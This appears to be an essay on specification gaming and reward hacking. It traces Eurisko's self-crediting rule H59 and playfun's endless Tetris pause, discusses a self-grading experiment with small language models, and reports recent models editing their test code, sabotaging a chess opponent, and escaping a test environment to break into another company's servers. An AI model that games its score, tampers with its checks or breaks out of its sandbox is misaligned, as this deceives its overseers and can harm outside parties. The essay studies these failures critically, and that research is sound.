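| Super Mario Bros. | Reliably finished the first two levels, and had limited success on the third | No |
| Adventure Island | Finished several levels, then jumped into a skull surrounded by fireballs | No |
| Pac-Man | Died on the first level with 13 dots left | No |
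| The Karate Kid | Reached the last round of the opening tournament and lost | No |
| Bubble Bobble | Reached level 5 | Yes, and it helped |
| Color a Dinosaur | Coloured two dinosaurs more or less at random | No |
| Tetris | Completed no lines | Yes, until the run ended |

In Bubble Bobble and The Karate Kid, playfun got further than Murphy had in the recordings it learned from. It did so in The Karate Kid even though the main aim is to reduce the opponent's health and learnfun can only identify values that go up.

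In Pac-Man, playfun dodged the ghosts with great precision for much of the level. Eventually it was so far from the remaining dots that none of its futures reached them, and it ran into the ghosts rather than pausing as it did in Tetris. It evidently had no general tendency to pause when it was doing badly. Murphy mentions START among the motifs only for Bubble Bobble and Tetris, the two games in which he reports that playfun paused.

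Seven games are a small sample, and some of these results come from a single run. Murphy later wrote in the abstract of *Learnfun and Playfun*, a talk for programmers, that the method works on "dozens of games without modification", though he added that some of the results were "hilariously bad".

### Whether to take away the START button

The simplest repair would be to forbid playfun from pressing START. Murphy found the button annoying but was reluctant to ban it, because pausing had been useful in Bubble Bobble. In his instructions, he describes the milder option of editing the recording so that START appears for only one frame at the beginning. He lets users decide whether that is cheating. He also warns that if playfun pauses a lot, it "probably has no idea what it's doing, anyway".

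In the paper he suggests letting playfun skip a turn instead, leaving the game on the same frame and trying again with new futures. This would keep the benefit of the long pause in Bubble Bobble but remove the reward for waiting, since no counter can advance if no frame passes.

Neither change would have made playfun good at Tetris. Without the START button, it would have had to let the last piece fall and would have lost the game with no lines completed.

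## What later writers took from the two stories, and what holds up

Lenat described H59 as a strange bug and called what it did "finessing" Eurisko's evaluation mechanism. A year later, Johnson made it sound more deliberate, ending his article by saying that the rule "had learned how to cheat". Murphy told the Tetris pause largely as a joke. AI safety writers later used both incidents as examples of a general problem.

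### How two odd results became standard examples

People who discussed Eurisko online in 2008 and 2009 mostly wanted to know whether a program could keep making itself smarter. One writer asked in 2008 why Eurisko had stalled, given that it could rewrite even the rules it used for rewriting rules. Another proposed in 2009 that volunteers rebuild it, because nobody had confirmed Lenat's results. Neither writer mentioned H59. At least one reader objected that the rebuilding proposal would be a step towards dangerous AI.

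In a March 2008 conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro warned that a chess-playing robot might add to its own count of wins instead of playing. The paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives*, also describes a real case, Eurisko's self-crediting rule H59. Omohundro calls the rule a "parasite" and adds that companies are vulnerable to similar parasites.

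The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy submitted *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* on 7 April 2013, six days after Murphy's paper came out. He writes that examples of wireheading by machines are very rare, and both of his come from Eurisko. One is H59, for which he quotes Omohundro's description. In the other, Lenat would come in some mornings to find the program "dead". It had changed its own rules so that avoiding errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then avoided errors by doing nothing for the rest of the night.

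Yampolskiy credits this story to Lenat in 1983, but it is hard to know how reliable it is. The quotation is chatty and in the first person, whereas Lenat calls himself "the author" in the Eurisko paper, so it may come from an interview or a popular article. If the story is accurate, it resembles the Tetris pause more than H59 does, because the program in the story, like the one that paused Tetris, got a good score by doing nothing.

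The name "specification gaming" came later. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, used it for a public list of examples in 2018, and she and her colleagues used it in the title of a DeepMind post in 2020. The term "reward hacking" was already in use by 2016, when Amodei and colleagues wrote about it.

### What changed in the retelling

In Lenat's account, H59 added its name to new conjectures, and in Johnson's, to new concepts. In Omohundro's version, the rule listed itself among the proposers of other highly rated rules. The Eurisko page on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI, similarly describes it as claiming to have created other heuristics. The trick is the same in every version, but the differences suggest that some of these writers weren't working from Lenat's own paragraph. For Eurisko, Omohundro cites a companion paper by Lenat (1983) and gives the wrong journal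 name. That paper covers learning and discovery in general, and leaves the program's design to the next paper in the series.

The LessWrong page also compares some of Eurisko's heuristics, including this one, to viruses. "Parasite" is a fair description of a rule that lives off other rules' work, but "virus" fits less well, because a virus copies itself and Lenat says only that H59 spread its name. The page adds that taking credit would cause Eurisko to use the rule more often. Lenat doesn't say this about H59, but it follows from Eurisko's preference for heuristics with a high Worth.

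Yampolskiy writes that Lenat solved the problem by separating the code for the reward function from the code that Eurisko could modify. Lenat didn't say which code he protected, and protecting the rating formula alone wouldn't have stopped H59.

A popular encyclopedia entry on reward hacking covers both incidents. It says H59 had the highest possible rating, a harmless error, since Lenat wrote "nearly the highest" (999 out of 1000). The entry's claim that Murphy's program "learned" to pause Tetris is more misleading. Playfun found the pause by searching ahead in a single game, not by losing many games and gradually discovering that pausing helped.

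The entry also defines reward hacking as something that happens to an AI trained with reinforcement learning. Neither program used reinforcement learning in the modern sense, so neither example fits a strict reading of the definition.

### If a program can edit its own score

The usual lesson from H59 is that a program will take over its evaluator if it can. Lenat's paragraph shows only that this happened once. Africa and Ting tested the idea under more controlled conditions.

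They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In one version, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1, and that grade was its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure. In a third, it gave no grade.

When Llama controlled its own reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the outside score stayed around 0.05. Without self-grading, the outside score was about 0.20. Africa and Ting also measured how much the models overrated their work by subtracting the outside score from the self-grade. For summaries, this gap was about 0.92 when the self-grade was the reward and 0.55 when it had no effect on the reward. So more than half of the overrating occurred without any incentive, and control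 of the reward added about 0.37.

Part of this result is unsurprising. When the self-grade was the whole reward, a good summary received no more reward than a bad one, so training did not push the model toward better summaries. The outside measure for summaries was also rough, because it counted words shared with a reference summary, and a good summary can share few of them. The film reviews allow a cleaner comparison because each has a right answer. For the reviews, the gap was about 0.20 when the self-grade was the reward, and close to zero or negative when it wasn't.

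The experiment therefore supports the lesson, at least for small models with an easy way to tamper. The researchers asked for a grade every time, so the models didn't have to discover that they could influence the score, whereas Eurisko had to stumble on a rule that let it do so.

Omohundro would object that access to the score isn't enough to make a system tamper with it. His chess robot will edit its win counter if its goal is to make the counter as large as possible. But a robot that wants to win games has no reason to, because it can work out that editing the counter wins none. He even expects such a system to protect its measure of success from corruption.

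That seems right for a program that has an explicit goal about the world and can predict what its actions will do. Eurisko had no such goal to check its ratings against. Today's language models don't fit the description very well either, because developers train them with rewards and can't write the intended goal into them directly. Yampolskiy expected a protected reward function to work for systems less capable than people, but thought a superintelligent system might break the protection, get someone else to break it, or pressure its designers.

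He also worried that a program without access to its reward function might be less capable. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) argues that a program that invents new kinds of concepts also needs new ways of judging them, because a fixed evaluator can't score things its designer never anticipated. The paper describes Eurisko as an early attempt at an evaluator that could extend itself, and says that some of Eurisko's heuristics ended up "capturing the very criterion that scored them".

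H59 did something slightly different. It left the criterion alone and falsified the records, whereas in Yampolskiy's story of the "dead" program, Eurisko changed the criterion itself. A designer could use this distinction by letting a program revise its criterion for an interesting result but not the log of which rule produced it. That would stop H59, but the program could still adopt a bad criterion, such as one that rewards doing nothing.

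Cao and Yang suggest checking any stand-in measure against real outcomes whenever they become available. They would also keep a new concept only if it continued to be useful, for example if the program did worse without it. H59 would have failed this test, because the other rules would have made the same conjectures without it. But the test takes a lot of computing time. Lenat would have had to repeat long runs with different rules removed, and Eurisko's search for Traveller fleets took over a thousand hours.

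None of this would have helped with Tetris, where the pause would have scored just as well with the evaluator locked away.

### Learning the goal from a person

Playfun pursued objectives that learnfun had inferred from Murphy's play, but it never completed a line of Tetris. A program can therefore learn from human behaviour without learning the goal of the task.

The Tetris case may only show that learnfun, which looked only for numbers that go up, was better suited to Super Mario Bros. than to Tetris. A better program might have given more weight to completed lines than to the few points for dropping a piece quickly.

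A better program would still have had to choose between explanations that fitted the recording equally well. Suppose someone plays Tetris normally for a few minutes. The number of completed lines goes up, and so do the score, the number of pieces and the clock. "Complete lines", "raise the score" and "keep the clock running" all fit this recording. They lead to different moves only in situations that the recording doesn't include, such as a nearly full board with the pause button available. Another hour of normal play wouldn't show which goal the player had. A person would have to demonstrate what to do on a nearly full board, or say that a paused game is no good.

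Having more objectives doesn't necessarily help either. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) argue in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* that an AI has to weigh several factors that may conflict to stay beneficial to people. Playfun had dozens of objectives, but they all came from the same recording and had the same gaps.

Asking people to judge the results can fill some of these gaps, but it creates another proxy, because people can only judge what they see. Africa and Ting mention a robot gripper that was supposed to pick up an object but learned to put itself between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be holding the object. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training language models on human feedback can make their answers more persuasive to the people judging them even when the answers are wrong. These cases support the lesson from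 Tetris better than Murphy's single run does, because Learnfun's crude assumptions can't explain them.

### Cheating without a plan

Later writers also cite H59 and the Tetris pause as evidence that selection alone can produce self-serving behaviour, though both examples need some qualification. Eurisko gave H59 a high rating, but Lenat doesn't report that the rule produced a line of successful descendants. Playfun did select among plans, but nothing suggests that its objectives included keeping itself or the game going. It paused because the paused game scored better, so "self-serving" is an odd description of its behaviour.

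A 2011 experiment with simulated organisms is a better example. To block mutations that raised the basic rate of reproduction, the experimenters paused the simulation after each mutation, tested the new organism separately, and rejected it if it reproduced faster. The organisms then evolved to respond to cues in the test environment by holding back from reproducing there. When the experimenters removed those cues, new organisms evolved that held back at random, so some of them passed the test. Selection had produced behavior that looks very much like deception in organisms that had no understanding of the test.

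A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that it matters for capable AI. H59 couldn't have known what Lenat wanted, and playfun couldn't have known what Murphy wanted. A modern language model can read its instructions and usually explain what they are for. If ignorance caused the old failures, more capable systems should have fewer of them.

Recent evidence doesn't support this. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that the newest models sometimes changed the code that tested or scored them on software and AI research tasks. Some looked for a ready-made answer in the task's files and submitted it. In another 2025 study, Palisade Research asked models to beat a stronger opponent at chess, and some tried to delete or modify the opponent's chess program. In July 2026, two OpenAI models without their usual safeguards escaped a test environment and broke into the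 servers of another company, Hugging Face, to get the solution to a test.

These models could often work out how someone was testing them, which H59 could not. That makes the old cases a poor guide to what capable systems will do next. Lenat found the problem by watching H59 run, and nothing in the rule concealed it. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, because good grades could affect whether people use it. Their experiment didn't test for this, and nothing in Eurisko or playfun corresponds to it.

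The sceptic is right that we can learn little from the old programs about how a capable model reasons, but there is no sign that understanding the task is enough to stop a model from gaming its score.

### What a list of examples leaves out

Both incidents now appear in collections of similar stories. People record the times a program exploited a loophole, but rarely the times it had one available and didn't exploit it. Sixty examples could therefore come from a hundred systems or a million, so the collections don't show how common the behavior is.

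One example is enough to prove that specification gaming can happen, which is the usual defence of these stories. This was worth proving in 1983, but mathematics has since made it less informative. Skalse and colleagues called a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected score can never lower the true one. They proved in 2022 that if a system can choose from every possible policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true measure does, or if one of the two measures is constant. Loopholes are therefore to be expected in almost any imperfect objective. A designer needs to know how often a particular search method will find them and how much damage they do.

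Anecdotes are poor evidence here, partly because the best stories get repeated most. The Tetris pause is funny and fits in a sentence. Far fewer people mention that the same program also benefited from pausing in Bubble Bobble, or that it ran into the ghosts in Pac-Man without pausing. Success stories have the same problem. Cao and Yang point out that AM, Eurisko's predecessor, owed much of its apparent creativity to the way Lenat had written its concepts, because random changes to the code often produced meaningful mathematics.

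Experiments can provide better evidence, but Africa and Ting, like Osei, added the loophole themselves, so their results can't show how often real systems contain one.

Researchers could still measure how often both failures occur. Now that Eurisko runs again, someone could count how often its random edits credit the wrong rule, and how often that raises a rule's rating. Murphy's code is public, so anyone can play Tetris with it a hundred times, using different recordings, and report how often it pauses and never resumes.
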